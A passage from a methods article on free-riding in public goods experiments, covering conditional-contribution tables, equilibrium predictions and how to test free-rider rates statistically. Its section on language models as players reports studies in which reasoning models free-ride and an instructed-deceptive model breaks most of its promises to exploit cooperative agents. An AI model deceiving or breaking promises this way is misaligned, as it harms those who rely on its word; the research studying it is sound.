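Fischbacher and Gächter used each student's individual table in their own simulations. They also simulated a population in which everyone gave exactly what they expected others to give. Contributions then stayed at about 8, so the way people form expectations does not cause the decline. People's expectations fall because contributions fall, and contributions fall because most conditional contributors give less than they expect from others. Replacing every student's table with the average one hardly changed the path until the last rounds, when real contributions kept falling and simulated ones levelled off.

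The simulation based on the students' own tables and the fitted equations followed the average contribution closely, partly because Fischbacher and Gächter estimated the equations from the same ten rounds. If the tables had predicted behaviour perfectly, a contribution would have risen by one token for each token the table predicted. It rose by 0.24, and the student's stated belief accounted for most of the rest.

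Contributions can also decline because of how people react to giving more or less than the average. Ashley, Ball and Eckel's *Motives for Giving* reanalysed Isaac and Walker's 1988 data and a 1995 experiment by Andreoni to see which motive fitted best. Someone who cares only about the total amount of the good should give less when others give more. Someone who gives only for the warm glow should not react at all. Someone who wants to match the others should adjust by the same amount whether they gave more or less than average. Someone who dislikes inequality, especially when they lose out, should cut back sharply after giving more than average and raise their gift only a little after giving less.

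Ashley and colleagues found most support for this last pattern, which lowers contributions even when none of the players are free riders. For example, if one player gives 10 and another gives 4, and the first then cuts back by 3 while the second adds 1, their average falls from 7 to 6.

### An equilibrium built from people's own tables

Fischbacher and Gächter needed to know what each player expected others to give to predict that player's contribution. In *Predicting voluntary contributions by "revealed-preference Nash-equilibrium"*, Wolff (2025) asks whether an equilibrium can predict contributions without that information. Wolff treats a person's contribution table as their list of best replies. A revealed-preference Nash equilibrium is a set of contributions in which each player gives what their table specifies for the amounts the others give.

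Wolff illustrates this with pairs of players who can each give 0, 1 or 2. A quarter of a large population are free-rider types, half are matchers who always give what the other player gives, and a quarter are partial matchers who give 1 whether the other player gives 1 or 2. Two matchers have three equilibria, since they could both give 0, both give 1 or both give 2. Wolff assumes that players reach the equilibrium that is best for both.

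| A player of this type gives | Paired with a free-rider type | Paired with a matcher | Paired with a partial matcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-rider type | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Matcher | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Partial matcher | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If players meet at random, 43.75% of them give 0, 31.25% give 1 and 25% give 2. In this example, three measures of free-riding differ widely. Non-contributors make up 43.75% of players and free-rider types 25%, but the free-rider rate is 0%, because everyone who gives nothing is paired with someone who also gives nothing.

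Wolff calculated predictions from tables that earlier participants had filled in and compared them with eight sets of one-shot decisions by 1,464 other people. Six of the sets came from other researchers' published experiments. Wolff compared the predicted and actual shares of players at each of six levels of giving. The root-mean-square error was about 13 percentage points for Wolff's predictions, 30 for the prediction that everyone gives nothing, and 22 and 18 for two established models of people who care about others' payoffs.

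Wolff's prediction was the best of the four in all five sets of two-player games. In the three sets of three-player games, it did about as well as the model Arifovic and Ledyard designed for public goods, which was the better of the two established models. Its success is surprising because an equilibrium seems to require that people know how others will respond, and in seven of the eight data sets they didn't have this information.

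In the eighth, Wolff showed each participant their partner's table before they chose. The full experiment had 152 participants. Leaving out pairs whose tables had no equilibrium, the equilibrium predicted the exact contribution of 51% of them. Picking one of the six levels at random would be right 17% of the time. Predicting that everyone gives nothing was right 41% of the time, which was not significantly different from 51% at the 5% level. The case for the equilibrium therefore rests more on predicting the distribution of gifts than on predicting each person's gift.

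In 50 cases, the pair's tables allowed more than one equilibrium. Only 36% of these participants chose the contribution from the equilibrium that was best for both players, while 26% chose one from an equilibrium with medium or low giving and 36% chose one that fitted no equilibrium. Wolff suggests that this disagreement leads to uneven giving at the start of repeated games, after which contributions decline as Fischbacher and Gächter describe. If so, a group might sustain contributions by agreeing beforehand which equilibrium to aim for.

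### Conditional contribution or confusion

All these results assume that people who fill in a rising table want to give more when others do, but they may instead have misunderstood the game. Someone who sees that earnings rise with the others' contributions might wrongly conclude that their own best contribution rises too, and would then fill in a rising table only out of self-interest.

One way to check is to replace the other players with computers, whose earnings benefit no one. A player who understands the game and gives only to help others should then give nothing. Maxwell Burton-Chellew, Claire El Mouden and Stuart West reported such a test in 2016. People divided into the same types with computers as with other people, and those who understood the game less well gave more. The researchers also found that passing the standard control questions did not guarantee understanding.

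The last finding weakens the most common reply to the objection. Fischbacher and Gächter required every student to answer all ten control questions correctly before the experiment began, and concluded that the students understood the game. They can also point out that the answers were stable. Students who had already played ten rounds filled in much the same tables as those who had not, and the 2001 participants gave almost identical answers when they filled in the table again afterwards. But a misunderstanding can also be stable, especially if the feedback shows only a group total.

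Wolff took more precautions. All the participants had already taken part in at least one public goods experiment and four others, and they could see the payoff for every combination of choices. They filled in the table three times in one session. Even so, 57% changed their answers too much to meet Wolff's standard for stable preferences, which allowed a change of about one step in every row on one of the three occasions. The changes could reflect confusion, indifference or a real change of mind, but in any case a player's type is uncertain when it is based on one table.

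Baader and colleagues tried to separate preferences from mistakes directly. Either could explain the pattern in their eight games, since people also make more random errors when the errors cost them little. In a second study, participants played 64 games, enough to estimate the size of each person's errors and the weight they gave to other people's payoffs. That weight was significantly positive for most participants. This supports the view that much conditional cooperation reflects preferences rather than mistakes, although the games did not use the 21-row table.

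Confusion is more likely to make the measured share of free riders too low than too high. A selfish player who misunderstands the game may fill in a table that rises with others' contributions and so count as a conditional contributor, but few people who want to give would enter zero in all 21 places by mistake. In Fischbacher and Gächter's data, leaving out the 10% of students who fitted no type raised the weight of the table in predicting contributions from 0.24 to 0.44, so removing noisy answers made the method more accurate.

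### Language models as players

In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven copies of a language model played a contribution game for 15 rounds, with 20 tokens each per round. In every round, each copy joined one of two groups, only one of which let members pay to reward or punish each other. Each group's contributions grew by 60%, and its members shared the total equally. The researchers counted any copy that gave 5 tokens or fewer as a free rider, so their figures include some easy riders, who gave a little.

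| Model | Average contribution out of 20 | Share giving 5 or less |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |

The five reasoning versions, which work through a problem at length before answering, gave less than the four older kinds of model. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning does not necessarily lead to cooperation. But o3-mini's average rises with the amount of reasoning, so the difference may have more to do with how the companies trained each model. The option to change groups also alters the incentives, because a model alone in its group gets back 1.6 tokens for each token it gives, which makes giving everything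 its best reply. Newer models have since replaced all the models tested.

None of these figures shows how a model would respond to each possible level of giving by the others. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) tried to infer types from play instead. They trained classifiers on simulated games between players with fixed strategies, such as always cooperating, always defecting or copying the other player's last move, and used the best classifier to label the records of real games between models. This method has the same problem as counting zeros, because if the others never cooperate, then after the first round a player who copies them looks the same as one who always defects.

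Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, came closer to the strategy method. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies and turn them into programs. They could then run each of 9,216 programs against every possible history of a short game. They told the models to be either selfish or public-spirited, so the share of each type was the researchers' choice rather than a finding.

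When Willis and colleagues simulated users who copied whichever model and instruction earned more, large groups ended up mostly selfish and badly off. But in their public goods game, the total return per unit contributed is always 2, so each player's own return falls from 0.5 in a group of 4 to 0.03 in a group of 64. Players in larger groups therefore also had a much stronger incentive to free-ride.

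Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, also assigned the types by instruction, using one small model, Gemma-3-12B. Four copies shared a resource that some of them had to give up income to maintain. A copy told to be deceptive earned 3.8 per round, while the three benevolent copies earned 2.1 each. When the players could send messages, the deceptive copy earned 7.1 and the others 1.4. In the two-player games, the deceptive model broke 84% of its promises to cooperate.

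AI can also affect contributions without making any decisions. In *Cooperation and coordination when others may use AI*, Atella-Suri and Kube (2026) ran a public goods game with people who could not use AI themselves, some of whom knew that other members of their group might consult it. Those who knew this contributed less and reported lower beliefs about how much others would give and how much was appropriate. The share of conditional contributors stayed largely the same. The same mix of types can therefore give less because people expect less of one another. An experimenter who looked only at contributions could mistake this for a rise in the number of free-rider types.

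## Testing whether two free-rider rates differ

In the five-person example, the free-rider rate is 40% at the Nash equilibrium and 0% at the Lindahl equilibrium. Both rates are exact solutions of the same model, so a statistical test of the difference adds nothing. Comparing 2 out of 5 with 0 out of 5 would give a p-value of 0.44. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the true rates were equal. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05, so this difference would not count as significant. Testing ten copies of the same five people would give a p-value far below 0.001, although the copies add no information.

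A test is useful when chance affects the data. For example, another sample of people from the same population would have a somewhat different free-rider rate. Simulated players who learn by trial and error can settle on different strategies from one run to the next. A group playing a mixed equilibrium may have more or fewer free riders than the equilibrium predicts on average.

### Simulated economies

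Suppose a researcher draws random five-person economies from each of two income distributions, solves them, and finds average free-rider rates of 40% and 40.5%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across economies. With 1,000 economies from each distribution, the p-value for the difference is 0.58. With 100,000 it is about 0.00000002. The difference is half a point in both cases, and the p-value falls only because the researcher simulated more economies.

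White, Rassweiler and colleagues make two objections to significance tests on simulation results in *Ecologists should not use statistical significance tests to interpret simulation model results*. The number of runs determines the p-value, and researchers can easily add more runs. Researchers also know from the start that the hypothesis of no difference is false, because the programmer gave the two sets of runs different parameters. Their main example is a model of lobsters, sea urchins and seaweed on rocky reefs, which Marzloff and colleagues ran 24,000 times to compare three assumptions about how lobsters feed. The test gave a minuscule p-value, but Marzloff and colleagues looked at the results and judged that the assumption made little difference. White and colleagues agree with ignoring the p-value but not with judging by eye. They would decide beforehand how large a difference matters,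 then measure the actual difference.

For free-rider rates, this means reporting the size of the difference and how it varies across economies. An average difference of half a percentage point could come from a 20-point difference (one player in five) in one economy out of 40 and no difference in the others. A researcher comparing two equilibria of the same economies can show this by listing the difference for each economy.

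White and colleagues accept significance tests in a few cases, such as comparing a simulation with real data or simulating an experiment to find out how many observations it needs. Games between language models are a harder case because each run costs money and nobody knows in advance whether two models will free-ride at different rates, so sampling error matters. But a larger budget still makes it possible to get a smaller p-value by running more games, and the size of the difference matters as much as in any other simulation.

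### Choosing a test

The rest of the section uses one example. An experimenter puts 100 players in each of two conditions and finds 40 free riders in one and 25 in the other. The right test depends on how the experimenter collected the data.

| Data | Test | What has to be independent |
|---|---|---|
| Different players in each condition, who do not affect one another | Two-proportion z-test or chi-square test, or Fisher's exact test if the counts are small | Players |
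| The same players in both conditions | McNemar's test | Players |
| Different groups in each condition, with one rate per group | Rank-sum test or permutation test | Groups |
| The same groups in both conditions, with one difference per group | Signed-rank test or sign-flip test | Groups |
| Individual choices, along with each player's group and other characteristics | Logistic regression with group effects | Groups |

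If all 200 players are independent, the two-proportion z-test applies. Across both conditions, 65 of the 200 players free-ride, or 32.5%. If the true rate were 32.5% in both conditions, the difference between two samples of 100 would have a standard error of √(0.325 × 0.675 × 2/100), or 6.6 points. Dividing the observed difference of 15 points by this standard error gives z = 2.26 and p = 0.024. A chi-square test gives the same p-value, since its statistic is the square of z.

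Both tests use a smooth approximation to the true probabilities, which becomes poor when some expected counts are below about five. Fisher's exact test avoids the approximation by calculating the probability of every way of dividing the 65 free riders between the two conditions, and gives p = 0.034.

The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 2 to 28 percentage points. It is more informative than the p-value because it shows that the data are compatible with both a trivial difference and a very large one.

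### Players in the same group

Players in a contribution experiment usually belong to groups, and what one does affects the others. The within-group correlation measures how similarly members of a group behave. It is 0 if one player's free-riding doesn't help predict whether the others in the group free-ride, and 1 if everyone in a group always behaves the same way.

With m players per group and a within-group correlation of ρ, N players carry about as much information as N/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. *What Catches the Eye?* (2026), a study of infographics in which each participant made about 12 choices, uses this formula to work out the smallest effect it could detect. If the 100 players in each condition were in groups of five and ρ is 0.3, the divisor is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2, so they count as about 45 independent players. The standard error rises by a factor of √2.2, z falls from 2.26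 to 1.53, and p rises from 0.024 to 0.13. The confidence interval then runs from −4 to 34 points.

In this case, a within-group correlation as small as 0.09 pushes p above 0.05. The experimenter can estimate the correlation from how much the groups' free-rider rates vary. When the overall rate is 40%, the rates of groups of five would have a standard deviation of 22 percentage points if members chose independently, and 32 points if the correlation were 0.3.

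The correlation can also be negative. In the efficient equilibrium of the five-player threshold game, each group has exactly two free riders, so if one player free-rides, another in the group is less likely to. If every group played that equilibrium, every group's rate would be 40% and there would be no sampling error. A test that treated the players as independent would then be too conservative.

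A simpler approach is to calculate one free-rider rate per group and compare the 20 rates in one condition with the 20 in the other. The rank-sum test, also called the Mann–Whitney test, ranks all 40 groups from lowest to highest and adds up the ranks in each condition. It then calculates how often a random division of the groups would give sums at least as far apart. A permutation test makes the same calculation using the difference in average rates instead of the rank sums. The permutation test suits groups of five because a free-rider rate can only be 0, 20, 40, 60 or 80%, so many groups tie.

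Logistic regression keeps the individual choices and can allow for other factors, such as income. It compares the odds of free-riding, which are 40 to 60 in one condition and 25 to 75 in the other, giving an odds ratio of 2. If choices within a group have a correlation of 0.3, the 95% interval for this ratio is roughly 0.8 to 4.9. Giving each group its own constant does not work when each group plays under only one condition, because the constants would absorb the difference between the conditions. The analyst can instead treat the group effects as random draws from a common distribution, or cluster the standard errors by group, which allows any pattern of dependence within a group.

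*Corruption Perceptions and Revealed Behavior* (2026) is a laboratory study in which three citizens repeatedly interacted with the same judge. It reruns its analysis of the citizens with standard errors clustered by group and reaches the same conclusions. Its 99 groups are enough for this adjustment to work well. The main analysis of the judges uses one observation per judge, so it does not need the adjustment.

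### The same players under two conditions

If the same 100 players took part in both conditions, the z-test no longer applies because it assumes two separate groups of players. McNemar's test uses only the players who behaved differently in the two conditions. Suppose 20 of the 40 free riders in the first condition free-rode only there, and 5 of the 25 in the second free-rode only there. If the condition made no difference, each of these 25 players would be equally likely to have free-ridden in either one, and a split at least as uneven as 20 to 5 would have a probability of 0.004.

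The totals alone do not determine the p-value. If 35 players had switched one way and 20 the other, the rates would still be 40% and 25%, but p would be about 0.06. Using the same players helps most when few of them change their behaviour for unrelated reasons.

McNemar's test also requires the players to switch independently of one another. Suppose the 100 players are in 20 fixed groups. In five groups, four players each stop free-riding in the second condition. In a sixth group, four players start, and in a seventh, one does. The count is still 20 against 5, but the players who switched come from only seven groups. A sign-flip test takes each group's net change, which is 4 for five groups, −4 for one and −1 for one, and computes the total for every combination of signs. There are 128 combinations, and 28 of them give a total at least as far from zero as the observed 15, so p is 0.22 instead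 of the 0.004 from McNemar's test.

*DreamBench-SWE* (2026), a test of memory in AI systems that write software, makes the same correction. It runs 60 tasks three times each, so it calculates the net difference for each task and treats the 180 results as 60 clusters.

### Few groups

With few groups, a test on group rates cannot produce a small p-value, however much the conditions differ. With four groups in each condition, there are 70 ways to divide the eight groups into two sets of four. The two most extreme divisions are those in which every group in one condition has a higher rate than every group in the other, so the smallest two-sided p-value is 2/70, or 0.029. If a single pair of groups is out of order, p rises to 0.057.

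| Groups per condition | Smallest p, different groups (rank-sum) | Smallest p, same groups in both (signed-rank) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.029 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.008 | 0.063 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.031 |
| 10 | 0.00001 | 0.002 |

Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, had the same people play ten rounds in which they could pay to punish one another and ten rounds in which they could not. Ten groups stayed together throughout, so a signed-rank test on them could give a p-value as low as 0.002. The other players changed groups every round. Fehr and Gächter list 18 groups per condition for these players, but the players came from only three sessions of 24 people each. If the session is the unit of analysis, the smallest possible p-value is 0.25, however much punishment raised contributions.

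Experiments with language models often have this problem too. In *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (2026), groups of ten AI agents played 108 public goods games, three in each of 36 conditions. With so few games per condition, a rank-sum test between any two conditions cannot give a p-value below 0.10. Comparing all the games with public contributions to all those with anonymous ones puts 54 games on each side, but this tests the average effect of visibility across three models and several other settings.

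An ordinary t-test on the group rates can give a lower p-value than the rank-sum test, but only by assuming that the rates are normally distributed. With rates of 60, 60 and 80% in one condition and 0, 20 and 20% in the other, the t-test gives p = 0.005 and the rank-sum test gives p = 0.10. Six rates are too few to check the normality assumption.

Collecting more data within each group does not help much either. *Placebo inference on treatment effects when the number of clusters is small* (2018) analyses an experiment with about 2,000 games per session but only three treated and three control sessions for each hypothesis. In its simulations, a t-test designed for clustered data produced too many false positives, while the placebo test and two alternatives produced them at about the intended rate.

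### Repeated rounds and sessions

If each of the 200 players makes ten decisions, the experimenter has 2,000 decisions but still only 200 players. If the correlation between one player's decisions is 0.5, the 1,000 decisions in each condition count as about 182 independent ones, before accounting for any correlation within groups. Healy (2026) calls this a huge problem in *ExpEcon Methods*, a set of teaching slides, and gives the example of ten sessions in which 12 people play 20 rounds in changing groups. Those sessions produce 2,400 decisions but far fewer independent observations.

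Ashley and colleagues found strong dependence between rounds even among players who changed groups every round. A player's contributions in the previous two rounds helped predict their next one. The researchers concluded that reshuffling groups does not make decisions independent from round to round.

The simplest solution is to reduce each independent unit to one number, such as its free-rider rate over all rounds or its rate in a round chosen in advance. A researcher interested in the decline can instead use the change from early to late rounds. Choosing the round after seeing the data is a mistake, because the researcher could pick the one with the largest difference.

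The unit of analysis should include everyone who could have influenced one another before the decision being tested. This is the group if groups stay the same, and the session if players change groups within it. In the first round, before any feedback, each player decides independently whether to give nothing, but whether a player who gives nothing is a free rider still depends on the group.

Economists disagree about how to treat sessions when the players in them do not interact. People in the same session may behave alike because they heard the same explanation or came at the same time of day. Frechette (2012), in *Session-effects in the laboratory*, finds that the standard remedies are sometimes inadequate and that researchers sometimes misunderstand them. *Clustering Standard Errors at the "Session" Level* argues that clustering by session can produce false positives, since the standard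 errors may be smaller than when clustering by participant or decision group. Clustering by session also cannot separate the effect of a condition from the effect of a session if every session has only one condition. Andreoni reduced this problem by running his two conditions at the same time in adjacent rooms.

### How many groups an experiment needs

Power is the probability that a test will detect a difference of a given size if one exists. If the true free-rider rates are 40% and 25%, an experiment with 100 independent players in each condition has a power of about 63%. If the players are in groups of five with a within-group correlation of 0.3, the power is only about 34%. Each condition needs about 150 independent players, or 330 players in 66 such groups, to reach the usual target of 80%.

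Larger groups are a poor substitute for more groups. If the correlation between players in the same group is 0.3, 20 groups provide no more information than 67 independent players, however large the groups are.

Low power also makes significant results misleading. With 20 groups of five in each condition, a difference has to be at least 19 points to be significant. Since the true difference is 15 points, every significant result in the right direction exaggerates it. An experimenter who plans a replication around a published difference of 19 points or more will recruit too few groups.

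### Several comparisons

An experiment with five treatments, like each of Wang and colleagues' sets of two-player games, allows ten pairwise comparisons of free-rider rates. If no treatment had any effect and the ten tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 40%. The tests overlap because each treatment appears in four of them, so the actual chance is lower but still well above 5%.

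Holm's method corrects for making several comparisons. The researcher orders the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Suppose three comparisons give p-values of 0.010, 0.024 and 0.30. The first is below 0.05/3, or about 0.017, and the second is below 0.05/2, or 0.025, so both are significant. If the smallest were 0.020 instead, it would be above its threshold and testing would stop, so 0.024 would not be significant either.

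*An 'Inverse' Experimental Framework to Estimate Market Efficiency* (2026) applies both corrections. Its original tests treated every row of data as independent. The new tests cluster the rows by game and use Holm's method across 24 comparisons. The comparisons that lost significance had very small differences that had looked significant only because there were so many rows.

### Claims of no difference

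A p-value of 0.13 does not show that two free-rider rates are the same. In the clustered version of the case, differences of −4 and 34 points are both compatible with the data. A researcher who wants to claim there is no important difference needs an equivalence test, which starts by setting the largest unimportant difference. If that margin is 10 points, the rates count as equivalent when the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between −10 and 10.

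This takes more data than people often expect. If both conditions had a free-rider rate of 32.5%, with 20 groups of five per condition and a within-group correlation of 0.3, the interval for the difference would still run from −16 to 16 percentage points. The test would need at least 53 groups per condition to succeed.

Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, had groups of six language-model agents contribute to a pool over ten rounds. If the pool fell short, a catastrophe might destroy what the agents had kept. Four of the five models contributed about the same amount at every positive level of risk. Showing that contributions do not differ in this way requires evidence that any differences are small, since a test with few games could easily miss a large one. They treat each of their 3,950 games as one observation, because the six players share a history,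 and calculate confidence intervals by resampling whole games. Each model played ten games in each condition, so its 600 decisions per condition count as ten observations.

### Telling two equilibria apart

A test of whether two rates differ is less useful when theory already predicts the possible rates. In the two mixed equilibria of the five-player threshold game, players give with probabilities of about 0.62 and 0.38. If 12 of 20 players give, the probability of that result is 17.7% in the first equilibrium and 2.5% in the second, a likelihood ratio of about 7 to 1 in favour of the first. A researcher who thought the two equally plausible before the experiment should now put the probability of the 0.62 equilibrium at about 88%, assuming no other explanation is possible.

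The two probabilities add up to 1, so each giver multiplies the ratio by 0.62/0.38, or about 1.63, and each non-contributor divides it by the same number. There are four more givers than non-contributors here, so the ratio is 1.63 to the fourth power, or about 7. If the players are at the 0.62 equilibrium, it takes about 26 of them, on average, to reach a ratio of 20 to 1.

But other explanations may fit almost as well. Getting 12 givers among 20 players is only 1.5 times as likely at the 0.62 equilibrium as it would be if every player had flipped a coin. A likelihood ratio of 20 to 1 against coin-flipping would take about 104 players.

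How the givers are spread across groups can matter more than their number. If the 20 players were in four groups and each group had exactly three givers, the data would favour the equilibrium in which exactly three players give. This result is certain in that equilibrium but has a probability of only 1.4% in the equilibrium where each player gives with probability 0.62, a ratio of about 71 to 1. If the groups instead had 5, 4, 2 and 1 givers, the total would still be 12, but the data would rule out the equilibrium with exactly three givers.

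Bolle (2017), in *A Behavioral Theory of Equilibrium Selection*, applies this approach to 16 threshold games with four players. He estimates the shares of players who follow different equilibria instead of looking for a single one that everyone plays. Between 50% and 65% choose the most or second most efficient of the equilibria that treat players fairly. Another 10–30% do the same without regard to fairness. About 10–20% always contribute and 5% never do. When the threshold required all four players to contribute, at least three-quarters of players did, although two leading theories of equilibrium selection predict that nobody would.

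Bolle estimates the shares in two ways. Maximum likelihood finds the shares that make the observed choices most probable. It is useful for ranking models, but the best-ranked model may still fit badly. Minimum chi-square finds the shares that bring the predicted counts closest to the observed ones, and the researcher can then test whether the remaining gap is larger than chance would produce.

Bolle also points out that one-shot games cannot distinguish a population in which everyone gives with probability 0.62 from one in which 62% of people always give and the rest never do. Repeated play can separate the two, because people who choose at random will switch back and forth. But it also lets players adapt to one another, so later rounds may reflect what they have learned.

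### Auditing published tests

Andreoni compared fixed groups ("partners") with reshuffled groups ("strangers") and reports that 34.3% of partners and 20.5% of strangers gave nothing over the ten rounds, with t = 4.06. These are rates of non-contributors, not free riders in the sense used here. Getting that t-value requires treating the 30 partners as 300 independent decisions and the 40 strangers as 400. With one observation per person, t would be about 1.28 and p about 0.20.

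Individual players are not independent here either. The only independent observations are the six groups of partners and the two sessions of strangers, and a rank-sum test on them cannot give a p-value below 0.071. Only the first round was played before the players had influenced one another. In that round, 5 of 30 partners and 6 of 40 strangers gave nothing (p = 0.85).

The two overall rates also do not match the figures for the separate rounds, which average 32.7% and 21.0%. Using these averages would reduce t from 4.06 to 3.44, even assuming 700 independent decisions.

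None of this shows that the two kinds of group behave alike. In every round, a larger share of partners than strangers gave nothing, but the evidence was much weaker than a t-value of 4 suggests. Croson's replication, which found that partners gave significantly more, had the same limitation. According to Andreoni and Croson, it had six fixed groups of four and two sessions of 12 reshuffled players. Their tally of 13 comparisons, four of which found no difference, is also hard to interpret, because a small experiment that finds no significant difference may have missed a large one. Combining the sizes of the 13 differences would be more informative than counting how many were significant.

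Wang and colleagues avoid the problem of repeated rounds by averaging each group's results over 20 rounds and comparing the averages with rank-sum tests. The remaining weakness is that they count pairs that share members as independent, so a treatment with 110 people has 110 observations instead of 55. Each pair in the first session shares a member with up to two pairs in the second, so if the results of such pairs had a correlation of 0.2, the standard errors should be about 18% larger. That could change a borderline result, but not a large difference. Repeating the tests with the first session alone would show whether the overlap matters.

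Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues report free-rider rates for language models without confidence intervals. The rates for o1-preview (51%) and the high-reasoning version of o3-mini (30%) each come from a single run of 105 decisions. If those decisions were independent, the difference would have a p-value of 0.001. But with one run per model, we can't estimate how much the rate varies from run to run, so no valid test is possible. The other models had five runs each, enough for a rank-sum test comparing two of them to give a p-value as low as 0.008.

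Testing the broader claim, that reasoning models free-ride more than traditional ones, requires comparing models rather than runs. A rank-sum test on the rates of the five reasoning versions and the four traditional models gives p = 0.048, and a permutation test on the average rates gives p = 0.087. But three of the five reasoning versions are the same model, o3-mini, at different settings. If they are counted as one model with an average rate of 12%, both tests give p = 0.029. All three calculations are defensible, so a researcher who chose among them after seeing the results could report either a significant or an insignificant difference.
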